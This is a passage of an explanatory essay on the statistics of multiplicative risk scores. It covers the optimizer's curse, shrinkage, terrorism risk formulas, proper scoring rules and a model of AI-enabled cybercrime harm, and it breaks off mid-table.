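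The multiplication is correct only if the pieces of news are independent once we know whether the event happens. The agent therefore has to merge or discard adjustments with the same underlying cause, to avoid counting shared evidence twice. Its Brier scores were lower (better) than those of agents that searched the web, weighed the evidence in prose and then named a probability. The improvement ranged from 1% to 28% across all nine combinations of three models and three question sets. For GPT-5.4 on the prediction market Kalshi, the score fell from 0.103 to 0.087.

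The new method also changed what the agents searched for and how they calculated the starting probability, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying. Cao and colleagues found that the adjustments improved on the starting probability alone in every setting, but this may only show that the extra news was informative.

The calculator test and the immigrant question suggest that accuracy depends heavily on choosing suitable factors. When people make the judgements, it isn't clear who should choose the factors. Henrion and colleagues found no difference between the researchers' factors and people's own. In a small trial by Armstrong and colleagues, 11 people who made their own splits did worse than 11 who were given one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

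Language models seem to be poor at predicting which subquestions will matter to their own forecasts. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the factual questions on which their forecasts of basketball games would disagree, then compared these with the actual disagreements across nine forecasts per game. The two lists overlapped less than they would have if the questions had been shuffled between them at random. This suggests that an analyst who wants to know where a model's forecasts are uncertain should compare several complete forecasts instead of asking the model for a list in advance. It doesn't show that models would choose bad factors for a product, because a factor can matter without causing disagreement.

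## What goes wrong when the scores are used to rank or choose?

An advertising platform shows the ad with the highest score, and a security agency protects the targets at the top of its list. Some cases reach the top because their true values are high, and others because their estimates are too high. Scores that are right on average over all cases are therefore usually too high for the cases at the top.

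### The highest scores are too high

Fan, Si and Zhang (2022), in *Calibration Matters*, give an example with two ads that both have a true click rate of 0.5. For each ad, a model independently predicts either 0.6 or 0.4, with equal probability, so its predictions are right on average. The platform shows the ad with the higher prediction. That prediction is 0.4 only if both ads get 0.4, which happens a quarter of the time, so it averages

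$$0.75 \times 0.6 + 0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.55$$

The true rate is still 0.5. The calibration ratio is 1 over all the predictions but 1.1 for the ads that users see.

Fan and colleagues also looked for the effect in real click data from the advertising company Criteo. Among the 2% of test cases with the highest predictions, their model predicted 3.2% too many clicks, and among the top 10% it predicted 3.9% too many. Standard recalibration methods still left an excess of 1.6% to 2.3%. They attribute most of this to selection, but they had also deliberately given the test data a different mix of cases, which may explain some of it. The errors are small partly because the model learned from almost 13 million examples, and few risk analysts have that much data.

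Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that the problem is general. If someone chooses the option with the highest estimated value, they should expect it to be worth less than the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $\hat{v}_c$ and $v_c$ be the estimated and true values of the chosen option, and $\hat{v}_b$ and $v_b$ those of the option that is truly best. Then

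$$\hat{v}_c - v_c \;\ge\; \hat{v}_c - v_b \;\ge\; \hat{v}_b - v_b$$

The first step holds because no option has a higher true value than the best one, and the second holds because no option has a higher estimate than the chosen one. The last expression averages zero because the estimates are unbiased, so the chosen option's overestimate averages at least zero.

For three equally good options with independent normal errors, Smith and Winkler find that the estimate for the chosen option is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations. For ten options, the average is 1.54. The overestimate is smaller when the options really differ, because the best one is easier to identify. If three options are one standard deviation apart, the average is 0.54 standard deviations. Smith and Winkler's paper originally gave this last figure as 0.22, and they corrected it in 2007.

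The choice may still be the best one available. A blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the error is in the value people expect from their choice. An agency may be right to protect the target with the highest score, but it will probably overestimate how many lives this saves.

Scores avoid the bias if they are calibrated so that cases with the same score have an average outcome equal to that score, provided that the errors in different cases are unrelated. If ads with a predicted click rate of 0.6 had an actual click rate of 0.6, it wouldn't matter that the platform had picked them for their high predictions. In the example by Fan and colleagues, those ads have a click rate of 0.5. To avoid the bias in a product score, the product itself has to be calibrated, not only its factors.

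### Why more factors make it worse

Suppose an agency scores 100 items that are all equally risky, and each factor has an independent log error with a standard deviation of 0.5, as in the earlier examples. The ranking is then due entirely to error. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so with one factor the top score is typically $e^{2.51 \times 0.5} = 3.5$ times too high. With five factors, the log error of the product has a standard deviation of 1.12, and the top score is typically about 16 times too high.

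| Items compared | One factor | Two factors | Five factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 5.9 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 5.1 | 9.9 | 37 |

A reviewer who checked the top item's five factors one at a time might not notice anything wrong. Each is typically about 1.75 times too high, an ordinary error for estimates this uncertain, but multiplying them makes the total score about 16 times too high (1.75⁵ ≈ 16).

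The error is smaller when the items' true risks also differ, as they do in practice. If the true risks have a log standard deviation of 1, the highest of 100 scores is typically 8 times too high with five factors and 1.8 times too high with one. With five factors, the top-scoring item usually does have a high risk, about 5 times the typical level, but its score is about 43 times that level.

Errors common to all items change every score by the same proportion, so they don't affect the ranking, although they do the most harm to a total. Selection bias comes from errors that differ between items.

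The bias reverses when someone chooses the lowest risk. With five factors, the lowest score among 100 equal risks is typically about 16 times too low. A bank that lends only to the applicants with the lowest predicted losses should therefore expect to lose more than it predicted. A reader's comment on the blog post gives the example of builders bidding for a contract. The lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost and may lose money on the job, a problem known as the *winner's curse*.

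Correcting the average still leaves large errors in the highest and lowest scores. With five factors, the scores in the example average 1.87 times the true risk. Dividing them all by 1.87 corrects the average, but the top score is still typically 9 times too high, and the lowest is now about 31 times too low.

### Shrinking the scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a *prior*, a distribution that describes how the analyst expects the true values to vary, before seeing any estimates. The analyst then ranks the options by the resulting averages, which are less extreme than the original estimates.

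For a product score, the calculation is simplest on the log scale. Suppose the true log risks are normally distributed with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and the log errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. An item with a log score of $y$ then has an expected log risk of

$$m + w\,(y - m), \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

If $\tau$ is 1, the weight $w$ is 0.8 for the score with one factor and 0.44 for the score with five. A score of 100 times the typical risk shrinks to 40 times with one factor and to 7.7 times with five. These are medians. To get the expected loss, the analyst has to multiply them by about 1.1 and 1.3 respectively. If all the items are equally risky, $\tau$ and $w$ are zero and every item has the same score after shrinkage.

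Shrinking leaves the order unchanged when all scores are equally uncertain, but it can change the order when they aren't. Suppose a hazard scored with one factor comes out at 20 times the typical risk, and a hazard scored with five factors comes out at 50 times. Shrinking reduces these scores to 11 and 5.7 times the typical risk, so the first hazard now ranks higher.

The method works only if the prior is roughly right, and Ben-Haim asks where an analyst would get one. If $\tau$ is really 0.5 but the analyst assumes 1, the five-factor item that scored 100 shrinks to 7.7 when it should shrink to 2.2. One solution is a *hierarchical* model, which estimates the prior from the scores. The variance of the log scores is $\tau^2 + \sigma^2$, so subtracting $\sigma^2$ gives $\tau^2$. But this requires a good estimate of $\sigma$, and experts tend to understate their uncertainty, which makes $\sigma$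 too small and the scores shrink too little. The model also treats all items as members of one population, so the score of a nuclear plant on a list of warehouses would be pulled towards that of a typical warehouse.

Fan and colleagues estimate the weight by training their model twice with different random starting points. Disagreement between the two versions indicates $\sigma^2$, and the spread of the predictions indicates $\tau^2 + \sigma^2$. On the Criteo data, shrinking the original predictions in this way turned the excess of 3% to 4% into a shortfall of less than 0.5% and left the order of the ads unchanged. The method can't detect an error that both versions make, for example because the data lack an important characteristic of the user.

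Ben-Haim suggests an alternative that doesn't need a prior: choose the option that can tolerate the largest error and still meet a minimum requirement. Suppose two options have estimated values of 10 and 8, with typical errors of 4 and 1, and the chooser needs at least 6. The first option fails if its estimate is more than one typical error too high, and the second fails only if its estimate is more than two too high, so the second is safer. The chooser still has to know the typical errors, and the method doesn't correct the estimates.

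### A reversed ranking of targets

Rankings can also be wrong for reasons other than random error. In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) criticises the formula that US agencies used to set priorities for protection against terrorism. He objects, among other things, that it ignores correlations between the factors and that its scores can't show how best to divide a defence budget.

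Correlation can reverse a ranking, as in this invented example. An office building has guards and many workers by day, but neither at night. A stadium is hardest to secure when it is full. The two sites are equally likely to be attacked. Attacks on the office are equally likely by day and at night, and attacks on the stadium are equally likely when it is full and when it is not.

| | Office | Stadium |
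|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 0.1 by day, 0.9 at night | 0.7 when full, 0.1 when nearly empty |
| Deaths if it succeeds | 180 by day, 20 at night | 160 when full, 20 when nearly empty |
| Average vulnerability | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Average consequence | 100 | 90 |
| **Product of the averages** | **50** | **36** |
| **True average deaths per attack** | **18** | **57** |

Multiplying average vulnerability by average consequence gives the office the higher score, but an attack on the stadium kills three times as many people on average. The product leaves out the covariance between vulnerability and consequence, which is negative at the office and positive at the stadium.

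Careful definitions prevent this reversal. If the analyst averages deaths over successful attacks only, the consequence is 36 for the office and 142.5 for the stadium, and the products are 18 and 57. The National Research Council accepts that analysts could, in principle, estimate conditional factors like these and multiply them. It also objects that a simple product can't represent how a choice that affects one factor changes the others. For example, if the stadium adds guards, attackers may choose the office.

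### Attackers who respond

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give several examples of attackers responding to a defender's ranking. In one, the attacker knows how the defender has ranked five possible attacks. The attacker avoids the two ranked most likely, because the defender may be ready for them, and the two ranked least likely, because they may not work. The attacker therefore carries out the middle one, whichever it is, so any ranking turns out to be wrong. If the attacker instead chooses whichever attack the defender thinks is most likely to succeed, any ranking turns out to be correct, even a random one.

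In another example, the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the defender's scores. Brown and Cox invent a record of past attacks by elite and ordinary attackers.

| Successful attacks | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| **All attackers** | **505 of 1,100 (46%)** | **110 of 1,011 (11%)** |

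For each kind of attacker, type B works about twice as often as type A. Type A succeeds four times as often overall only because elite attackers have mostly chosen it. A defender who sees only the last row will strengthen the defences against type A. If this made all 1,100 type A attackers switch to type B, about 919 of them would succeed instead of 505.

Attackers can also investigate a target before they strike. In a third example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance, and a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can protect against B alone, which cuts the deaths from a successful B to 100,000, or partly protect against both, which cuts the deaths from either attack to 200,000. The table gives the expected deaths implied by Brown and Cox's figures. In the last row, the attacker chooses A if both attacks would work.

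| What the attacker can find out first | Protect against B only | Partly protect against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether A and B would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

If the attacker can't learn anything, the defender should concentrate on B. But an attacker who discovers that B would fail will try A instead, so dividing the protection is then better. Brown and Cox recommend *robust optimisation*, choosing the defence with the smallest expected loss in the worst case that the defender considers possible. Here that is partial protection against both. In an earlier paper, Cox recommends two-level models, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses the defence with the best result.

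### The dispute over the formula

Brown and Cox were responding to *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* by Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010). By Brown and Cox's account, Ezell and colleagues defended expected consequences as a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, for terrorism and natural hazards alike. They also doubted the main alternative, game theory, which models how attackers and defenders respond to each other. They thought it might give insights into the wrong game.

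Ezell replied to Brown and Cox in a letter that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know when they estimate the probability of an attack, and that toy examples don't prove that other methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't take account of information they don't have, and that one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim.

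Brown and Cox are right about the logic, but a counterexample doesn't show how often real rankings are wrong. On that question, they cite Philip Tetlock's finding that expert probabilities for political and military events were slightly less useful than random guesses. Ezell had pointed to a US military project for predicting crises that set a standard of 80% accuracy. According to an evaluation that Brown and Cox quote, simple models could come close to that standard by relying largely on past events, but would miss the start of every new conflict. This evidence casts doubt on the threat factor in particular, but neither side presented a test of a whole ranking of targets.

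In 2010 the National Research Council found threat, vulnerability and consequence a suitable framework for thinking about risk, but concluded that multiplying them was not an adequate way to calculate terrorism risk. It judged the Department of Homeland Security's models for earthquakes, floods and hurricanes to be near the state of the art, because they rest on extensive data and analysts have compared them with real events. It found many of the department's other models weak and not on course to improve. The department's threat estimates, for instance, depended on which experts were available. Even for floods, people respond to protection. Better levees encourage building on the land behind them, which raises the damage when a levee fails.

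Multiplication has remained in use. *Danger Zone*, a review of terrorism risk assessment published by West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, describes a part of the US Department of Defense that rates probability and consequence from 1 to 4 and multiplies the ratings. Its example of a consequence of 1 is the bombing of the warship USS *Cole*, and of a 4, a large attack with weapons of mass destruction. A minor attack with the highest probability rating therefore gets the same score, 4, as an existential attack with the lowest probability rating.

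*Danger Zone* also disputes the argument about adaptive attackers. It objects that attackers would have to know the analysts' probabilities, and that the argument would lead to calculating no probabilities at all. This is a fair answer to the example of the self-defeating ranking, but not to the examples with elite attackers or advance research, where attackers only need to know more than the defender about their own chances.

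Ratings on short scales can misrank hazards even without an adaptive attacker. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) finds that typical tables for turning frequency and severity ratings into priorities can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. When frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, decisions based on the ratings can be worse than random ones.

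## Which factors can be checked against outcomes, and which cannot?

To correct a product score, an analyst has to know how wrong its factors are, which an analyst can learn only from outcomes. A factor is *scoreable* if an analyst can compare its predictions with enough observed outcomes to measure its calibration. Predicted click rates can be checked within hours. Other factors take decades to check, and some can never be checked because the outcome that would settle the question doesn't happen.

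### What makes a factor scoreable

It depends on whether anyone sees the outcome, how often it occurs, how soon, and for which cases.

| Factor | Does anyone see the outcome? | How often and how soon? | For which cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent event, such as a click | Yes | Millions of times, within minutes | Every impression |
| Exposure, such as the debt at default | Yes | With each default, within a year | Only loans that default |
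| Rare event, such as reactor core damage | Yes | A few times in decades | Every plant in every year |
| Severity, such as the loss after default | Yes, once collection ends | With each default, but often years later | Only loans that default |
| Late step of a chain | Only if the earlier steps happen | Seldom | The few cases that get that far |
| Effect of a new technology | Never for a single case | Only through a comparison | Groups that are otherwise alike |

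Exposure can be harder to check than it looks. A bank knows what every borrower owes today, but it sees the debt at default only for those who default. In crime, exposure is the number of attempts, which often nobody counts.

There may also be far fewer independent outcomes than cases. Reitgruber cites a textbook's view that it is almost impossible to test credit risk statistically against a bank's accounts, because the accounts give only one result a year.

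### How many events a check needs

If an event has probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, the number of events has a mean of $np$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. For a rare event, the relative error of the estimated rate is therefore about

$$\frac{\sqrt{np}}{np} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

or 1 over the square root of the expected number of events.

| Relative error | Events needed | Trials if $p$ is 1 in 100 | Trials if $p$ is 1 in 10,000 |
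|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 400 | 40,000 |
| 25% | 16 | 1,600 | 160,000 |
| 10% | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

These errors are one standard deviation, so the 95% range is about twice as wide. After 16 events, the expected number could still be anywhere from 9 to 26. Testing calibration by score requires this many events at every level of the score, so ten levels require roughly ten times as many.

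A record without any events only puts an upper limit on the event rate. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no events in 300 trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, so 300 uneventful trials rule out rates above 1% with about 95% confidence. In general, the 95% limit is about 3 divided by the number of trials. But 300 uneventful trials are not enough to distinguish a rate of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 1,000, because no events would be the most likely result in both cases (97% and 74%).

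All these numbers are higher when events come in clusters. If outcomes within groups of $m$ cases have a correlation of $\rho$, the analyst needs $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times as many cases. For groups of 1,000 loans from the same year and a correlation of 0.01, that is about 11 times as many.

### Loan grades with no defaults

Banks face this problem with their safest borrowers. A grade with no defaults has an observed default rate of zero, but a bank that used that rate would calculate no expected loss. Katja Pluto and Dirk Tasche proposed a cautious method that assumes only that the bank has ranked its grades correctly.

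Suppose a bank has 500 borrowers in grade A, 300 in B and 200 in C, and none has defaulted. Grade A is the safest, so its default probability can't be higher than B's or C's. The highest value that A could have is therefore the one at which all three grades are equally risky, and the bank can use all 1,000 borrowers to find it. For grade B, it combines B and C. For grade C, it has only C's own 200 borrowers. In each case, the bank looks for the highest default probability that is still compatible with the record:

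$$(1 - p)^n = 1 - \text{confidence level}$$

| Grade | Borrowers used | Limit at 50% confidence | Limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.07% | 0.30% |
| B | 500 | 0.14% | 0.60% |
| C | 200 | 0.35% | 1.49% |

The method also works with a few defaults. If one borrower in grade C defaulted, grade A's limit at 95% confidence would rise from 0.30% to 0.47%, even though nobody in A had defaulted.

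These figures are limits, not calibrated predictions. Moving from 50% to 95% confidence multiplies them by more than four, and the data don't determine which level to use. At 95% confidence, the three default rates are also very unlikely to all be as high as their limits. Together the limits imply 6.3 expected defaults, which would leave only a 0.2% chance of a record without defaults. A bank that multiplies each limit by exposure and severity and adds the results therefore gets a total far more cautious than a 95% limit on the total would be. Correlated defaults call for higher limits, because one good year shared by all borrowers is weaker evidence of safety, and Pluto and Tasche give a version of the method for that case.

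### Steps that few cases reach

Each step in a chain leaves fewer cases for testing the next one. The table shows how many of 10,000 starts get through each step when every step has a probability of 0.1.

| Step | Cases that reach it | Expected successes | Relative error of the estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 100 | 9% |
| 3 | 100 | 10 | 30% |
| 4 | 10 | 1 | 95% |

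The fourth step is practically untestable, although the data set looks large.

One remedy is to start the test at the later step. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this when it measures how well AI models can attack simulated company networks, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). The model begins with access to the network, so no attempt fails at breaking in. One model completed a simulated 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 26% to 88%.

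More attempts would narrow that range, but the result of testing any step on its own may not hold for cases that reach that step through the earlier ones. Attackers who get into a real network may have found a badly protected one, which would make the next step easier, or may have alerted someone on the way in, which would make it harder. AISI says its results don't show how the models would perform against defended company systems.

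### Why a few losses decide the average

If severity is estimated by averaging the losses from $k$ independent events, its relative error is $c/\sqrt{k}$, where $c$ is the coefficient of variation of the losses. Sixteen events give a relative error of 25% if $c$ is 1, but $c$ is often much larger.

Suppose 999 in 1,000 events cost 100,000 and the remaining one costs a billion. The true average is 1.1 million. An analyst with records of 100 events has a 90% chance of seeing no large loss and calculating an average of 100,000, which is 11 times too low. If the records include one large loss, the average is 10.1 million, about nine times too high. No set of 100 events gives an average close to the true one. Here $c$ is 29, and reducing the relative error to 25% would take about 13,000 events, of which around 13 would be large.

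*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) quotes a survey of ransom demands that suggests a less extreme case. Among companies with revenue of $10 million to $50 million, the median demand was $0.33 million and the mean was $1.7 million. If the demands followed a lognormal distribution, this ratio of mean to median would imply a $c$ of about 5, so an analyst would need about 400 demands instead of 16.

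For some distributions, an average becomes more accurate very slowly as data accumulate. In a *Pareto* distribution, the chance that a loss exceeds $x$ is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$. When $\alpha$ is 1.1, the largest 1% of losses make up 66% of the total. The variance is infinite when $\alpha$ is 2 or less, so the formula $c/\sqrt{k}$ no longer applies. The mean is also infinite when $\alpha$ is 1 or less. With such distributions, an average of past losses may look stable for years until one loss changes it greatly.

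### Scores that reward honest forecasts

Enough outcomes are of little use if the analyst scores forecasts in a way that rewards the wrong answer. A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The Brier score has this property. If a forecaster believes the probability is $q$ but reports $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

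which is lowest, and so best, when $p = q$. The average absolute gap between forecast and outcome looks just as reasonable but isn't proper. A forecaster who believes 0.3 and reports it expects a gap of 0.42, and one who reports 0 instead expects only 0.3.

The log score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also proper. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that any proper score splits into miscalibration, lost information and remaining chance, as the Brier score does. Proper scores differ in how clearly they show errors about rare events. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, a forecaster who says 1 in 1,000 will on average get a Brier score less than 1% worse than the best possible, but a log score 66% worse. The log score is therefore the better guide for a factor in a product score, where a tenfold overestimate makes the product ten times too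 high.

Severity forecasts need a scoring rule that rewards forecasters for reporting their actual estimate of the mean. For example, if a loss has a 90% chance of being 10 and a 10% chance of being 1,000, its median is 10 but its mean is 109.

| Forecast | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (median) | 99 | 98,010 |
| 109 (mean) | 178 | 88,209 |

An analyst who picks the severity model with the lowest absolute error would choose the median, and an expected loss calculated with it would be 11 times too low. Squared error rewards the mean, but a few huge losses dominate it. Another rule for positive losses $y$ and forecasts $x$ is

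$$\frac{y}{x} - \ln\frac{y}{x} - 1$$

Its expected value is also lowest when $x$ is the mean. It depends only on the ratio of loss to forecast, so a large loan doesn't count for more just because of its size. It can't make up for large losses that are missing from the data.

### Scoring a forecast with a condition

A forecast of B given A is a statement about the cases in which A happens. Suppose A has a probability of 0.1 and B then has a probability of 0.5. If the analyst scored every case and counted "A didn't happen" as "B didn't happen", B would occur in 5% of the cases, and forecasters would get the best score by saying 0.05. Leaving out the cases without A solves this. The expected Brier score per original case for a report of $r$ is then

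$$0.1 \times \big[(r - 0.5)^2 + 0.25\big]$$

and the best report is 0.5.

With the log score, the parts of a chain fit together exactly. When A and B both happen,

$$-\ln P(A \text{ and } B) = -\ln P(A) - \ln P(B \text{ given } A)$$

An analyst can therefore score the first factor over all cases and the second over the cases with A. The sum of the two scores is the score for forecasting where each case stops.

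The rule rewards honesty only if the forecaster can't influence whether the condition occurs. Suppose an agency asks how likely an attack on each site would be to succeed if the site stayed unguarded, and then guards the sites with high estimates. A forecaster who finds a site hard to judge could give a high estimate so that the agency guards the site and the forecast is never scored.

Severity forecasts are conditional too, so good results overall say little about the safest borrowers, who hardly ever default.

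### Data for the severity-weighted check

To find out whether the probability errors depend on severity, which would make the total wrong, an analyst can weight each case by its predicted severity $s$ and compare

$$\frac{\sum p\,s}{\sum A\,s}$$

with 1, where $A$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The analyst needs both predictions, made before the outcome, for every case, including those in which nothing happened. The actual losses aren't necessary. A file of past incidents is not enough, however detailed, because it omits the cases that could have gone wrong but didn't.

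The check requires few cases when the error is large. In the earlier example with a total 76 times too low, 1,000 cases would include about ten severe ones, which would produce five events with a predicted severity of 10,000 each. The predicted weighted total for all 1,000 cases was only 658.

Where severe events are rare, it needs much more data than an ordinary count, because the precision depends on an effective number of events:

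$$\frac{\big(\sum p\,s\big)^2}{\sum p\,s^2}$$

Suppose 99,000 cases have a severity of 10, 1,000 have a severity of 10,000, and every case has a probability of 0.001. The analyst expects 100 events, enough to measure the plain calibration ratio to within 10%. But only one of those events is expected to be severe. Weighting by severity therefore reduces the effective number of events to 1.2, and the weighted ratio has a relative error of about 90%.

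Running the check separately for bands of similar severity shows where data are lacking. Höltgen proves that predictions calibrated within groups of approximately equal stakes give an approximately correct total, so the severities in a band don't have to be identical.

### Effects that need a comparison

Some factors describe a change, such as how much a new tool raises an attacker's chance of success. Each attempt happens either with the tool or without it, so no single outcome shows the effect. The analyst has to compare a group that has the tool with a group that doesn't, preferably assigned at random.

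Measuring how much a tool raises a success rate takes many more observations than measuring the rate itself. Suppose a tool raises the rate from 6% to 9%. Measuring the 6% alone with a relative error of 25% takes about 250 attempts. Measuring the three-point difference with the same relative error takes about 2,500 attempts with the tool and 2,500 without it, or 20 times as many in total.

For AI and cyberattacks, researchers can run such comparisons by giving an AI model to some participants and not to others. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a study of this kind, recommends concentrating on bottleneck tasks, where a small improvement could quickly lead to more successful attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* calls controlled studies the ideal, but notes that nobody can run a realistic one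 with the most capable state attackers, and that a study can test only existing systems.

Comparing the present with the past is easier but gives weaker evidence, because defences, prices and policing change too. Once most attackers use AI, nobody can observe what they would achieve without it. A ratio also fails for new kinds of attack, because there were no earlier attempts to multiply.

### A model of AI misuse, factor by factor

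The research organisation SaferAI developed the nine models in that paper to estimate how much AI adds to the harm from cyberattacks. Each has the same form:

$$\text{annual harm} = \text{actors} \times \text{attempts per actor} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}$$

In the one example the paper sets out in full, criminal groups of about ten people extort money from small and medium-sized companies. Without AI, multiplying the most likely values gives 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year. The paper's main results come from simulations instead.

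| Input | Value without AI (90% range) | What it rests on | Observed outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of this kind | 10 (1 to 40) | Membership of one criminal network, survey percentages, assumptions | None for this kind of group |
| Attempts per group and year | 200 (75 to 500) | Assumed working capacity, counts of successful attacks | Successes only |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | Judged probabilities for nine uncertain steps, informed by surveys | Very few records of failures |
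| Ransom per success | $165,000 ($50,000 to $400,000) | Company surveys, payment data | Yes, incomplete |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 ($300,000 to $1.5 million) | A company survey | Yes, as victims report it |
| Effect of AI on each factor | Varies | Benchmark scores and judgement | The scores, but not the effect |

The number of groups is itself a product. SaferAI assumes 700 members of criminal networks and takes 200 of them to be groups of the right size. It then multiplies 200 by 40%, 40% and 29% to account for their targets and methods, which gives 9. The three percentages come from different sources and describe attacks or attackers in general, so the calculation treats them as independent.

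Attempts and success are harder to separate than the table suggests. One of SaferAI's three estimates of the number of attempts starts from three or four successful attacks per person per year, or 35 for a group of ten, and divides by a success rate of about 10% to get 350. If the real success rate were 5%, the same calculation would give 700 attempts and still 35 successes. The records are therefore evidence about the product of the two factors, but hardly about either one alone. The model uses 200 attempts at a 6.4% success rate, which gives 13 successes a year, about a third of 35. But some of the underlying counts are per member of a network, a term the paper otherwise uses for a whole group. If all the counts referred to groups, the observed figure would be three or four successes a year, and the model's figure would be about four times too high.

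Damage is the easiest of the four factors to check against outcomes, though the data are poor. The recovery cost comes from a survey that asked companies about their most significant attack, so the average is probably too high. For ransoms, SaferAI took a reported average of $106,000, treated it as a median, and multiplied it by the previous year's ratio of mean to median to get $550,000. It then assumed that 30% of victims pay. The paper acknowledges that rare, catastrophic attacks may contribute much of the expected damage and recommends modelling them separately.

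None of this allows a severity-weighted check, which would need a list of attempts, including failed ones, with a predicted chance and a predicted loss for each. Attackers don't publish their failed attempts.

The effect of AI has the weakest support. SaferAI links each factor to one of two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, which measure how many of 40 security tasks a model can complete. Anyone can verify these scores, but the paper says that no objectively verifiable data connect a score with a change in a factor, so the link rests on judgement. Even the choice of benchmark is sometimes doubtful. SaferAI uses a test that includes cryptography as a proxy for success in ransom negotiations, though the paper says neither benchmark is ideal for this.

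In an earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), eleven experts made this link for a single probability and estimated that the AI models of the time might raise it by 5–10%. For the nine later models, nine human experts estimated the effects in one scenario, and a language model playing five experts supplied the rest. Where both gave estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The resulting increases in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Closer agreement wouldn't have shown that either group was calibrated.

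Some errors can be found without outcome data. A model that can complete a harder task is assumed to be able to complete easier ones too, so its estimated effect shouldn't shrink as the tasks get harder, but in the simulated experts' estimates it sometimes did. In two scenarios, access to the best AI of October 2025 even reduced the expected harm. According to the paper, this happened because the simulated experts judged that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, and because their ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowered the means.

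The formula omits one factor, the chance that attackers can get unrestricted use of a capable model. Omitting it has the same effect as setting it to 1, which SaferAI justifies on the grounds that people can still get around the safeguards of leading models. Developers could test this factor more directly than most others.

SaferAI also compared part of the product with a recorded total. The model implies that 100 criminals collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. Scaled up to an assumed 3,000 criminals, that is $600 million, compared with $813 million in recorded ransoms in 2024. This checks the model against outcomes, but only for ransoms, which are about a fifth of the modelled damage. The number of groups cancels out in the scaling, so the comparison doesn't test it. The comparison also covers only harm without AI, so it doesn't test the estimate of how much AI adds.

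Forecasts of that addition assume a particular level of AI capability, and capabilities change quickly. The paper defines "state of the art" as a model that completes 55% of the tasks in Cybench or 12.5% of those in BountyBench. Help Net Security reports that by May 2026 two newer models were solving almost all of the longest tasks in AISI's separate test suite, which leaves little room to measure further progress.

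In GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, experts estimated the chance that a self-spreading program would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled on the condition that a certain AI capability was widely available. By the end of the year, the capability either has or hasn't become widely available, so only one of the two forecasts can be compared with an outcome. That single outcome is weak evidence about the forecast, and it can't be used to check the tripling, which depends on both forecasts.

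In the comments on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post about SaferAI's approach, a reader asked whether such detailed estimates are more accurate than experts' direct estimates of the total. Nobody can yet answer that from a record of outcomes, but more of the inputs could become observable. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* suggests looking for AI-generated code in samples of malicious software and following what criminals say about AI tools in their forums. Such data could be used to check estimates of how many attackers use AI, but not estimates of how much damage the same people would have done without it.

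## What can be said about the total when only some factors have been checked?

A company estimates its yearly loss from phishing, emails that trick employees into giving away their passwords. In this invented example, it multiplies five factors:

50,000 × 4% × 25% × 1% × $200,000 = $1 million

A company's phishing risk score multiplies five factors: the number of phishing emails a year, the chance that an employee clicks on the link, the chance that someone who clicks enters a password, the chance that a criminal with the password steals money, and the average loss per theft. The company has measured the first three factors. An expert estimated the fourth, and nobody has checked the fifth.

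| Factor | Estimate | Calibration ratio | Corrected value | 90% range, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails per year | 50,000 | 0.80 | 62,500 | factor of 1.1 |
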